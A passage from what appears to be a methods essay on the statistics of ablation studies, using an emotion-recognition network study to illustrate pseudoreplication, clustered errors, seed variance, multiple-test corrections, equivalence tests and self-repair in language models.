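The standard error also reveals how similarly the two networks performed across clips. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{39}$ gives a standard deviation of about .35 for the differences. The networks' own standard deviations were .33 and .22, so the variance formula gives

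$$\rho = \frac{.33^2 + .22^2 - .35^2}{2 \times .33 \times .22} \approx .2$$

Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about .1 to .35. Even the upper end is below the .45 to .99 that Kotawala found between neighbouring models on a language leaderboard.

Pairing helped little because the correlation was so low. An unpaired test would have had a standard error of about .064 and a *t* of about 2.05. The two networks were evidently good at different clips, although they shared most of their design. If the differences were roughly normal, the lesioned network would have done better than the full one on about 14 of the 39 clips.

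The variation in these differences also limits how small an effect a test on 39 clips can detect. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or .16 here, to have an 80% chance of reaching *p* < .05. The test would usually have missed a real contribution of .08 from the transformer, and a study that did detect it would probably have overestimated it.

The comparison behind the Memory Fusion Transformer's best result is a little more secure. Removing its transformers lowered its score by .16 when it used all three modalities, with *t*(38) = 2.83. This again implies a standard error of about .057, with an interval of about .05 to .27 and a correlation of about .3 between the two networks.

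### Thirty-nine clips counted as 273

Five of Wu and colleagues' tests pool results from several combinations of inputs. The test comparing the Simple Fusion Transformer (SFT) with B1-LSTM, its variant without a transformer, uses 273 differences, seven for each clip.

This treats the seven scores for one clip as if they came from different clips, but they share the same speaker, story and ratings, and four of the seven combinations include the same words. If the transformer helps with a story when the network receives only the words, it may well help when the network receives the words and the face, so the test would count one piece of evidence several times.

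The thing that a test counts as one independent observation is called the unit of analysis, and counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is called pseudoreplication. The effect on the standard error depends on the number of measurements per unit, $m$, and on how strongly they are correlated within a unit, $r$. In survey research, Leslie Kish expressed it as the design effect:

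$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

To see where it comes from, suppose each of the $m$ differences for a clip has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of them has covariance $r\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the clip's mean:

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\,r\big]$$

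If the differences were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$, so the bracket is the factor by which clustering inflates it. The standard error grows by the square root of that factor, and *t* shrinks by the same factor as the standard error grows. Clustering has no effect when $r = 0$, but when $r = 1$ the seven differences in each cluster are identical, so the 273 values carry no more information than 39.

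Wu and colleagues did not publish the within-clip correlation, so the table shows *t* recalculated for several possible correlations. B2-Trans is the variant without an LSTM, and B3-MFN is the Memory Fusion Transformer (MFT) without its transformers. With 39 independent clips, *t* must be at least about 2.02 for *p* < .05.

| Comparison | Differences per clip | Published *t* | $r$ = .05 | $r$ = .1 | $r$ = .3 | $r$ = .5 |
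|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT minus B1-LSTM | 7 | 3.43 | 3.01 | 2.71 | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| SFT minus B2-Trans | 7 | 7.98 | 7.00 | 6.31 | 4.77 | 3.99 |
| B1-LSTM minus B2-Trans | 7 | 5.03 | 4.41 | 3.98 | 3.01 | 2.52 |
| MFT minus SFT | 4 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.21 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| MFT minus B3-MFN | 4 | 2.07 | 1.93 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.31 |

The claims differ greatly in how much they depend on the correlation $r$. The advantage of the SFT over B2-Trans would stay significant even at $r = 1$, where *t* would be 3.02. The advantage over B1-LSTM, published as *p* < .001, is borderline at $r = .3$. The pooled evidence that transformers help the MFT disappears at only $r = .05$, so the separate test with all three modalities is stronger evidence for that claim.

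### Which correlation matters

The $r$ in these calculations is the correlation between differences, which can be much smaller than the correlation between scores. If a clip is hard for both networks with every combination of inputs, its scores will be similar, but subtracting them removes the shared difficulty. The remaining correlation comes from clips that consistently favour one network over the other.

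*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention, found a correlation of .258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, it reports a design effect of 5.90, which reduces 2,400 answers to the equivalent of 407 independent answers. That correction applies to comparisons between prompts. Because every model answered every prompt, grouping the answers by prompt made comparisons between models more precise.

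But a small correlation between differences can still matter if the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by their 14 subjects and compared ten leading models in neighbouring pairs. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation between differences within a subject was only .036. With about 859 questions per subject, this gave a design effect of 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to detect their 6.6-point gap reliably from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. The gap came mainly from a few subjects, so thousands more questions on the same subjects would have added little evidence about how the models compare on subjects in general.

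The correlation in the emotion study could be low, because Wu and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of inputs, or substantial, because those networks shared an architecture and often took the same words as input. Anyone with the per-clip scores could compute it in a few minutes.

### Ten speakers

The 39 test clips also fall into groups, because they come from only ten people. A network that processes one person's voice or vocabulary well will probably do so in all of that person's stories. If the lesioned network is worse on three clips from the same speaker, a single characteristic of that speaker may be the cause.

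This affects even the tests on a single combination of inputs. Each speaker has 3.9 clips on average, so the design effect is about $1 + 2.9r$, where $r$ is now the correlation between differences from the same speaker. The threshold for *t* also rises to 2.26 if the test has ten independent speakers instead of 39 independent clips.

The text-only result has a *t* of 2.30, just above that threshold, if there is no correlation. At a correlation of .1, *t* falls to 2.03, below the threshold. The drop with all three modalities has a *t* of 2.83 without correlation. It remains above the threshold at a correlation of .1, where *t* is 2.49, but not at .2, where *t* is 2.25. These are again recalculations, and unequal numbers of clips per speaker would make the correction slightly larger.

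Each additional clip from the same speakers adds less information than the last. With ten speakers and a within-speaker correlation of .3, even an unlimited number of clips would carry no more information than about 33 independent clips, so 39 speakers with one clip each would provide more.

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether their networks generalise to new people, so speakers are the natural unit of analysis. Treating clips as independent would be reasonable for a narrower claim about new stories from the same ten people.

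### Testing at the right level

The simplest remedy is to average the differences before testing them. To compare the SFT with B1-LSTM, a researcher would average the seven differences for each clip and run a paired *t*-test on the 39 averages. The mean difference would still be .08, and the standard error would account for any correlation within clips. To account for correlation within speakers as well, the researcher would average each speaker's clips and run a *t*-test with 9 degrees of freedom on the ten speaker averages.

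Speakers with two clips then count as much as speakers with six. If every clip should count equally, a bootstrap can instead draw whole speakers, keeping all their clips and combinations of inputs together. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) tried both this approach and an ordinary bootstrap on 1,200 comparisons between research proposals, in 200 groups of six. Drawing whole groups widened the intervals for four language models by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 draws.

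Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, do the same job with a formula. For clip $i$ from speaker $c$ and $n$ clips in all,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds one speaker's deviations from the overall mean. If they all have the same sign, they accumulate before the squaring, and the standard error grows. Suppose one speaker's two differences are .3 and .2, and another's are 0 and −.1, so the mean is .1. The deviations add up to .3 for the first speaker and −.3 for the second, and the standard error is $\sqrt{.18}/4$, or .106. Treating each clip as its own cluster would give $\sqrt{.10}/4$, or .079.

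The correction can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has fewer questions per passage, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger.

A mixed-effects model can compare several models and account for several levels of grouping at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits each score as the sum of an effect of the model, a random effect of the question's group and a random effect of the question. Both random effects are necessary, and leaving out the question effect loses most of the benefit of pairing. On 1,497 questions grouped into 14 subjects, the standard error for a difference between two models was .0157 with only the subject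 effect and .0130 with both, close to the .0128 of an ordinary paired test.

However, that model gives each subject the same effect on every language model, so the subject effect cancels when the researcher compares two of them. It makes no allowance for a subject that favours one model over another, which is the kind of clustering that inflates the error of a difference. For the emotion study, a suitable model would need an additional effect for each combination of speaker and network:

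$$s_{i,c,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + v_{c,m} + \delta_{i,c} + \varepsilon_{i,c,m}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the average effect of network $m$, $u_c$ is how easy speaker $c$ is for all the networks, $v_{c,m}$ is how well network $m$ in particular does with that speaker, $\delta_{i,c}$ is how easy the clip is, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. The test of $\alpha_m$ then takes into account that a different ten speakers would have different values of $v_{c,m}$.

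### When there are few groups

Ten speakers are few for any method that estimates variation between speakers from the sample. *GYROval* (2026) cites Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller for a standard guideline of about 50 clusters (here, speakers). It puts the false-positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem on school mathematics questions generated from templates. Questions from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. Each test had 100 questions, and Qiu checked how often a 95% interval for a model's accuracy contained the true value.

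| Templates × questions | Interval assuming independence | Bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, drawing whole groups worked far better than ignoring them, but the intervals still missed the true value three times as often as they should have. Intervals for differences between emotion networks might be more accurate, because these were for one model's score and the correlation within templates was very high, about .74. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, likewise found that ordinary, bootstrap and clustered intervals were too narrow on small sets of right-or-wrong questions.

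Qiu addresses this by estimating the correlation from other data. For the emotion study, the training clips would be a poor source because the networks have already learned them. The validation clips would be better, although the researchers used them during development.

A sign-flip test on the speaker averages is another good option, because it does not need an estimate of the variance. Ten speakers give 1,024 patterns of signs, so a computer can check them all, and the lowest possible two-sided *p*-value is .002. The test assumes that, without a real effect, each speaker's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative.

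### A robot study that resampled whole scenes

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, dealt with repeated measurements in their main analysis. They took a frozen network that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and added a small corrector that takes over for 40 steps when the arm appears to be stuck.

For each of four tasks, they created 324 starting scenes and ran each scene three times with the corrector and three times without it. This gave 972 pairs of runs per task. Each run either succeeded or failed, so they used McNemar's test, but they warned that it treats the three repeats of a scene as independent. They therefore based their conclusions on a bootstrap that draws whole scenes and never splits the repeats. They call it a seed-cluster bootstrap because a random seed generates each scene. (These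 seeds have nothing to do with training runs.)

The corrector raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7) on a task that involves hitting a block with a hammer. The other three tasks showed no clear change.

The published rates imply that about 284 failures became successes and about 153 successes became failures. Treating all 972 pairs as independent would give an interval of about 9.3 to 17.6 percentage points, almost the same as the bootstrap's, so the design effect was close to 1. A likely reason is that the robot's behaviour is so random. Without any correction, three runs of the same hammer scene had different outcomes in 60% of scenes, so the repeats had little in common once the subtraction had removed the effect of the scene's difficulty. Wu and colleagues' pooled tests might also have held up, but confirming that would require a similar check.

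The pairing also prevented the more obvious mistake of crediting the corrector with every recovery. When Sheng and colleagues repeated the failed hammer runs, 63.5% succeeded with the corrector and 43.2% succeeded without it.

They applied the same bootstrap to their ablations, which compared variants of the corrector on 648 pairs for each of three tasks. Letting the corrector act for 80 steps instead of 40 lowered success by 4.2 points (interval 1.5 to 6.8). Replacing the detector of stuck movements with a simple timer lowered success by 2.2 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 0.3.

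### Software for paired tests

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that runs these tests on a table with one score per model and test item. Its `compare` function offers the sign-flip permutation test, a bootstrap test and McNemar's test, and adds a confidence interval for the mean difference. With 12 items or fewer, the permutation test checks every pattern of signs, so the library could run the exact test on ten speaker averages. The `cluster_ci` function draws whole clusters for its bootstrap. Chandrahas checked the routines against an established statistics package or by exhaustive calculation.

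The software cannot detect that two rows come from the same speaker, so the user has to average each speaker's rows first or specify which rows belong together. Otherwise, given 273 rows from the emotion study, `compare` would treat them as independent, as the original *t*-test did.

Paired tests also need the individual scores. Chandrahas had to use the weaker unpaired test to reanalyse a published comparison of nine language models because only their average accuracies were public. A table with one row per clip, listing the speaker, the inputs and every network's score, would let readers of a lesion study run any of the paired tests and estimate the within-speaker correlation.

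## Variation between training runs, multiple tests and claims of no effect

If Wu and colleagues had trained the Simple Fusion Transformer (SFT) again from different starting weights, it would have scored differently on the same 39 clips. A paired test across clips therefore compares only two particular trained networks. To claim that a component improves an architecture, a researcher has to train the versions with and without it several times each. Wu and colleagues report one set of scores per network and mention no repeated runs.

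If a researcher trains each version $k$ times and tests every run on the same $n$ clips, the variance of the average difference has three parts:

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{kn}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ measures how much the overall gap between the two versions changes from one pair of runs to the next, and $\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}$ measures how much the gap consistently differs from clip to clip. The last term covers everything else, such as a run that happens to do well on one clip. With a single run of each version, a test across clips leaves out the first term, and adding clips would not reduce it.

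That term could greatly affect the text-only result, where removing the transformer lowered the score by .13 with a standard error of about .057. Suppose that each version's average score had a standard deviation of .04 between runs (an invented figure, since the study did not measure it). The difference between the two versions would then have a standard deviation of .057 between runs, which would raise the combined standard error to .08 and lower *t* from 2.30 to about 1.6.

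*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies a similar model to a lesion of recurrence. It compares an LSTM with a network without memory on a game played across many maps. Before any run, the researchers wrote a plan that fixed the architectures, the training budget and the 30 seeds that both networks would share.

### How much training runs differ

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured where this variation comes from on two image tasks, two text tasks and one protein task. For each source of variation in training, they trained 200 networks, changing only that source's seed.

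Drawing a new training set from the available examples each time, and testing the network on those left over, produced the most variance in the results. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the search for good training settings 20 times with each of several search methods also added about as much variance as changing the initial weights. A researcher who varies only the initial weights, as most did at the time, therefore misses much of the variation.

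Holding the other sources fixed also makes each extra run less useful. If the runs share the same settings and data, their scores have some correlation $\rho$, and the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

This is the same design effect as before, with runs in place of clips. As $k$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging runs that differed only in their initial weights, even 100 of them, was never more precise than averaging about two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the search for settings gave a much more precise average on most tasks. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when every run had its own search.

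"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" proposes comparing two architectures, A and B, by how often A performs better. The researcher pairs runs of A with runs of B, calculates the share of pairs in which A performs better, and bootstraps a confidence interval for that share. A counts as better if the whole interval is above .5 and its upper end is above .75. If the two architectures' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and the runs are independent, a share of .75 corresponds to a difference in mean scores of about one standard deviation.

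They then simulated how often different rules would go wrong:

| Rule | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of wins in 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

The second rule missed so much because its threshold was about two standard deviations, chosen to match typical published improvements. The third rule is better but needs many pairs. If A wins three pairs out of three, every bootstrap sample also contains only wins, so the interval is the single point 100% and A passes. If the two architectures were equally good, A would still win all three pairs one time in eight.

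Newer measurements on language models also show large differences between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Their benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the researchers fixed the order of the data and changed only the initial weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same training recipe with new seeds produced about twice as much variance as the sampling of test questions. The usual error bar covers only the sampling of test questions. A lesion study can measure the variation between runs by training the full model several times before removing anything.

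The average effect across tasks can be stable between training runs while the effect on a single task varies. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from training on artificial sequences before real text. In three runs, the average gain across tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. With only one run, the researchers could have reported either a small harm to grammar or a small benefit.

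Sometimes a run fails completely. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), one of three runs of the same configuration diverged and the other two converged. B2-Trans, the variant without an LSTM in the emotion study, scored near zero and might have done better with another seed, although chance would then have to explain its failure on all seven combinations of inputs.

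### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often train both versions with the same seeds and analyse the differences in score, hoping to cancel some of the randomness, as pairing by clip does. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), this works only if the two versions' scores rise and fall together across seeds. Pairing does not reduce the variance if the scores are unrelated, and increases it if one version tends to do well when the other does badly.

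Pairing runs by seed works poorly for lesioned variants. A seed starts a random number generator, and the program draws numbers from it in order to set the initial weights. Without the transformer encoder, the program draws fewer numbers before it reaches the LSTM, so the LSTM gets different starting weights even though it has the same shape. The researcher can fix this by copying the starting weights of all shared layers from one version to the other and using a separate generator for the order of the training examples. But the encoder's weights have no counterpart in the lesioned variant.

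*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the loss of language models with 300 million parameters, using five runs per condition. The standard deviation was .0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, .0076 when only the weights varied, and .0072 when only the order varied. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but varying either one alone seems to produce nearly as much variation as varying both. Training a full model and a lesioned variant on the same data order may therefore achieve little if they start from different weights, because their final scores may still be almost unrelated.

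Pairing can be unreliable even when the networks have the same shape. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, compared methods that save computation by skipping training examples the network has already learned. For each seed, every method used the same initial weights and data order. Their published accuracies for three seeds imply a correlation of about .95 between their method and ordinary training, but about −.91 between their method and an earlier version of it. Pairing roughly halved the standard deviation of the difference in the first comparison and raised it by a third in the second. Both correlations come from only three points, so neither is a reliable guide to results with more seeds.

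Pairing also reduces statistical power when the correlation is close to zero. With three runs of each version, a paired *t*-test has two degrees of freedom and requires a *t* of 4.30 for *p* < .05, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired test, which has four degrees of freedom.

### The smallest possible p-value

With few seeds, some tests cannot produce a significant result whatever the data. The sign-flip test has this problem with few pairs of training runs, just as it does with few clips. With $k$ pairs there are $2^k$ patterns of signs, all equally likely if the component has no effect. A two-sided test counts the most extreme pattern and its mirror image, so the smallest possible *p*-value is

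$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^k}$$

The Mann–Whitney test, which is used for unpaired runs, has a smallest possible p-value too. The test ranks all $2k$ runs together, and the most extreme result is for one version to take the top $k$ places. The runs can be divided into two equal groups in $\binom{2k}{k}$ ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by that number.

| Runs of each version | Smallest *p*, paired sign-flip test | Smallest *p*, unpaired Mann–Whitney test |
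|---|---|---|
| 3 | .25 | .10 |
| 4 | .125 | .029 |
| 5 | .0625 | .008 |
| 6 | .031 | .002 |
| 8 | .008 | .0002 |

A paired study needs at least six seeds to reach *p* < .05 with the sign-flip test. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used the unpaired test with three runs per version and got exactly .10 on every measure. The paper explains that the test gives this value when every run of one version beats every run of the other, so it should not be read as a failure to find a difference.

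With only three seeds, even a large and consistent difference can give a high *p*-value. On one dataset, Shoeb and colleagues' method skipped 57.7 percentage points more of the backward computation than ordinary training did, with almost no variation between seeds. The sign test still gave *p* = .25, the lowest two-sided value that it or the sign-flip test can give with three differences. A *t*-based interval for the same difference ran from 57.64 to 57.83. The *t*-test has no such minimum because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check that assumption.

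### A protocol that could not find an effect

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a protocol to stop researchers from overclaiming when a new method improves accuracy by a point or two. The researcher trains the old and new versions with the same three seeds and calculates the difference for each seed. An improvement counts as significant only if a bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives *p* < .05, a threshold the test cannot reach with only three seeds.

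Du tried the protocol on six modifications to image and text classifiers, which raised accuracy by .64 to 1.82 points on average. The *p*-values ranged from .24 to .50. The value of .24 is possible because Du's program samples the sign patterns at random instead of listing all eight. Even a gain of 50 points would not have been significant under this protocol, so it can't distinguish a real improvement from a lucky one, although Du presents the lack of significant results as deliberate caution.

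Using the bootstrap interval alone would not solve the problem. With three differences, an ordinary 95% bootstrap interval runs from the smallest to the largest, so it lies above zero whenever all three are positive, which happens one time in eight when there is no effect. Du used a corrected bootstrap, but the correction cannot extend the interval beyond that range. Five of the six intervals were above zero.

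Du says that the protocol can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds. But with exactly five, the smallest possible p-value is .0625, which is above the .05 threshold, so the protocol needs at least six.

To measure false alarms, Du also compared two identical versions of the network, but trained both with the same seeds, so each pair consisted of one run done twice. Every difference was exactly 0 and every *p*-value was 1. This confirms that the training program is reproducible, but it cannot show how often random variation would produce a false alarm. Du could have measured that by training the same network with many different seeds, dividing the runs into two groups at random, and counting how often the protocol found a difference between them.

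### Thirty seeds and a one-sided test

With many seeds, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested their ablations over 30 paired seeds. Their network is a small transformer that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be right, based on how well the model did on the examples in its prompt. They measured calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

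The error was 18.12% without the network and 5.41% with it. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM of the same size raised the error to 5.45%, which was significant at *p* < .05. This supports a claim that the transformer is slightly better, but the difference is only 0.04 percentage points, compared with 12.7 from using the network, so the LSTM would do just as well for most purposes.

Dhar and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. If the result goes in that direction, the *p*-value is half what a two-sided test would give. They justified using one-sided tests by saying that the expected direction was clear in advance, because each ablation removes or degrades a component they had designed to help.

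However, an ablation is supposed to find out whether a component helps. Koutsiaris's small language model did better without its expert networks, and a one-sided test for harm could not have detected that improvement. The argument is even weaker for the LSTM, which is an alternative to the transformer, not a damaged version of it. The choice of a one-sided test also affects one of their conclusions. When they gave the network two input features instead of five, the error rose to 5.47% with a one-sided *p* of .03, which would be about .06 in a two-sided test.

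A two-sided test is the safer default for lesions. With five seeds, switching to a one-sided test is especially tempting because it lowers the smallest possible p-value of the sign-flip test from .0625 to .031.

### Correcting for several lesions

Dhar and colleagues compared 14 ablations or alternatives with their complete network on calibration error and mention no correction for the number of tests. If none of the 14 had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with *p* < .05 would be $1 - .95^{14}$, or about 51%.

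The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Sture Holm's method, published in 1979, gives the same protection and never yields fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the $m$ *p*-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with $.05/m$, the next with $.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The researcher stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold and counts that result and all later ones as not significant.

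Four of Wu and colleagues' lesion tests illustrate this. B1-LSTM is the SFT without its transformer, and B3-MFN is the Memory Fusion Transformer (MFT) without its transformers.

| Comparison | *p* | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT minus B2-Trans, all combinations | < .001 | .05/4 = .0125 | yes |
| MFT minus B3-MFN, all three modalities | .007 | .05/3 = .0167 | yes |
| SFT minus B1-LSTM, words | .03 | .05/2 = .025 | no |
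| MFT minus B3-MFN, four combinations | .04 | .05/1 = .05 | no |

The last result is below its own threshold but still fails, because the procedure stopped at the one before it. (The first and last tests also counted each clip several times, so their true *p*-values may be higher.)

To see why the method works, suppose that $m_0$ of the lesions have no effect. When the method makes its first false claim, the tests of all $m_0$ lesions still remain, so the threshold is at most $.05/m_0$. Each of their *p*-values has at most a $.05/m_0$ chance of falling below $.05/m_0$, so the chance that at least one does is at most .05. This argument does not require the tests to be independent, which is useful because lesion tests usually share a full model.

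Correction also raises the number of seeds a study needs. With four lesions, the smallest *p*-value has to be below .0125, and a sign-flip test needs at least eight seeds to reach that.

When correcting for multiple tests, researchers should count every lesion tested for the claim, even those left out of the paper. A researcher who tries ten lesions and reports the best four has had ten chances of a false positive. Writing down the planned comparisons before training makes the count easy to check.

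### How many runs a study needs

A correction for multiple tests makes it harder to detect real effects. The probability of detecting an effect of a given size is the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80%. If the real difference is $\Delta$ and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the number of pairs needed for a two-sided test at .05 is roughly

$$k \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

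The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the component's contribution is as large as $s$, the formula gives eight pairs, or about ten after allowing for the *t*-test's stricter threshold in small samples. If the contribution is half as large, the study needs about 34 pairs.

A researcher can roughly estimate $s$ from a few pilot runs. Extra runs do not reduce the error from having a limited number of test clips, because the term $\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}/n$ does not depend on the number of runs. The emotion study would need more speakers as well as new runs. One option is to divide all 49 speakers into training and test sets again for each run, following Bouthillier and colleagues' advice to use several random splits. The splits would share speakers, so their results would not be fully independent.

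### The Memory Fusion Transformer and human observers

A study with low power often finds no significant difference, and readers can easily mistake this for evidence that there is none. For example, the human observers scored higher than the MFT (.50 against .44), but the difference was not significant (*t* = 1.28).

Dividing the gap of .06 by 1.28 gives a standard error of about .047. The 95% interval for the human lead is then

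$$.06 \pm 2.02 \times .047$$

or about −.04 to .16. The data are therefore compatible with a small lead for the network and also with a human lead of .16. That upper value is as large as the drop from removing the MFT's transformers, which Wu and colleagues treated as an important effect.

If people really were .06 better, a test with this standard error would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. The interval is also too narrow to support claims about the architecture or new speakers, because it leaves out variation between training runs and treats clips from the same speaker as independent.

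The same caution applies to lesions that appear to make no difference. With voice and words, the MFT scored .33 both with and without its transformers. If the two networks' scores were about as closely related as they were with all three modalities, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −.13 to .13. The transformers could therefore be substantially improving or harming performance in that condition.

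### Testing for equivalence

To show that two networks perform equally well for practical purposes, a researcher must first decide how large a difference would matter. This margin, $\delta$, should be based on the purpose of the study and fixed before anyone sees the results. The usual test starts from the hypothesis that there is no difference. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the true difference is at least as large as $\delta$, so the researcher needs evidence against a difference that large to conclude that the networks are equivalent.

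The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range:

$$t_1 = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\delta - \bar d}{\text{SE}}$$

Both test statistics must exceed the one-sided threshold, which is 1.69 for 39 clips. This is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate, which excludes 5% at each end.

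Suppose Wu and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of .05 was too small to matter. The 90% interval for the human lead runs from about −.02 to .14, well beyond .05, so an equivalence test would not have shown equivalence. It would have succeeded only with a margin of about .14, which is more than a quarter of the human score. Choosing that margin after seeing the interval would make the test meaningless.

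A larger test set might have settled the question. If people and the network were exactly equal and the differences varied as much as they did here, a study would need about 300 independent clips to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within .05, but the whole dataset has only 193.

Often only one end of the interval matters for a lesion. An engineer who wants to remove a component to save computation needs to know only that performance will not fall by more than the margin, since a rise would be welcome. A single one-sided test is enough to check this.

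Where no sensible margin exists, the researcher can report how large an effect the data rule out. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* does this for one setting of a constraint on a model's weights, which raised the loss in some runs and lowered it in others. The interval rules out an improvement in the loss of more than .0049 with the smallest training budget and more than .0003 with the largest. Reporting both results simply as "no effect" would hide the fact that the first allows an improvement about 16 times as large as the second does.

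## What a performance drop says about a component's function

With enough speakers and training runs, a researcher can show that removing the LSTM lowers the score, and by how much. Wu and colleagues also concluded that recurrent connections are essential for carrying information from one window to the next, which is a claim about what the LSTM does. To infer this from a drop in the score, they had to make two assumptions, either of which could be wrong: that the drop reflects how much the network relied on the LSTM, and that the network relied on it only for this purpose.

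### Compensation by later layers

A test-time lesion can make a component look less important than it was, because the rest of the network may make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 32-layer language model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

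Researchers have measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A transformer adds every layer's output to a running total, then converts the total into a raw score, or logit, for each possible next word. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's highest-scoring word. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the later layers.

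For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because a lesion removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, when the researchers lesioned attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would seem to add only 0.3.

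This model learned to compensate without dropout, the random silencing of units during training that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with much smaller lesions, removing one attention head at a time while several models read ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

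$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next word and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Many attention heads in the later layers showed self-repair, meaning that other components compensated when the head was removed. The amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without it. Researchers therefore can't correct a lesion result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

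Part of this "repair" is only arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a scaling factor $S$, which is proportional to the total's overall size. If a lesion shrinks the total, the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is magnified:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, although no other component has compensated for its removal. With a ratio of 1.04, the logit would rise by 0.08. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warned against treating this figure as precise.

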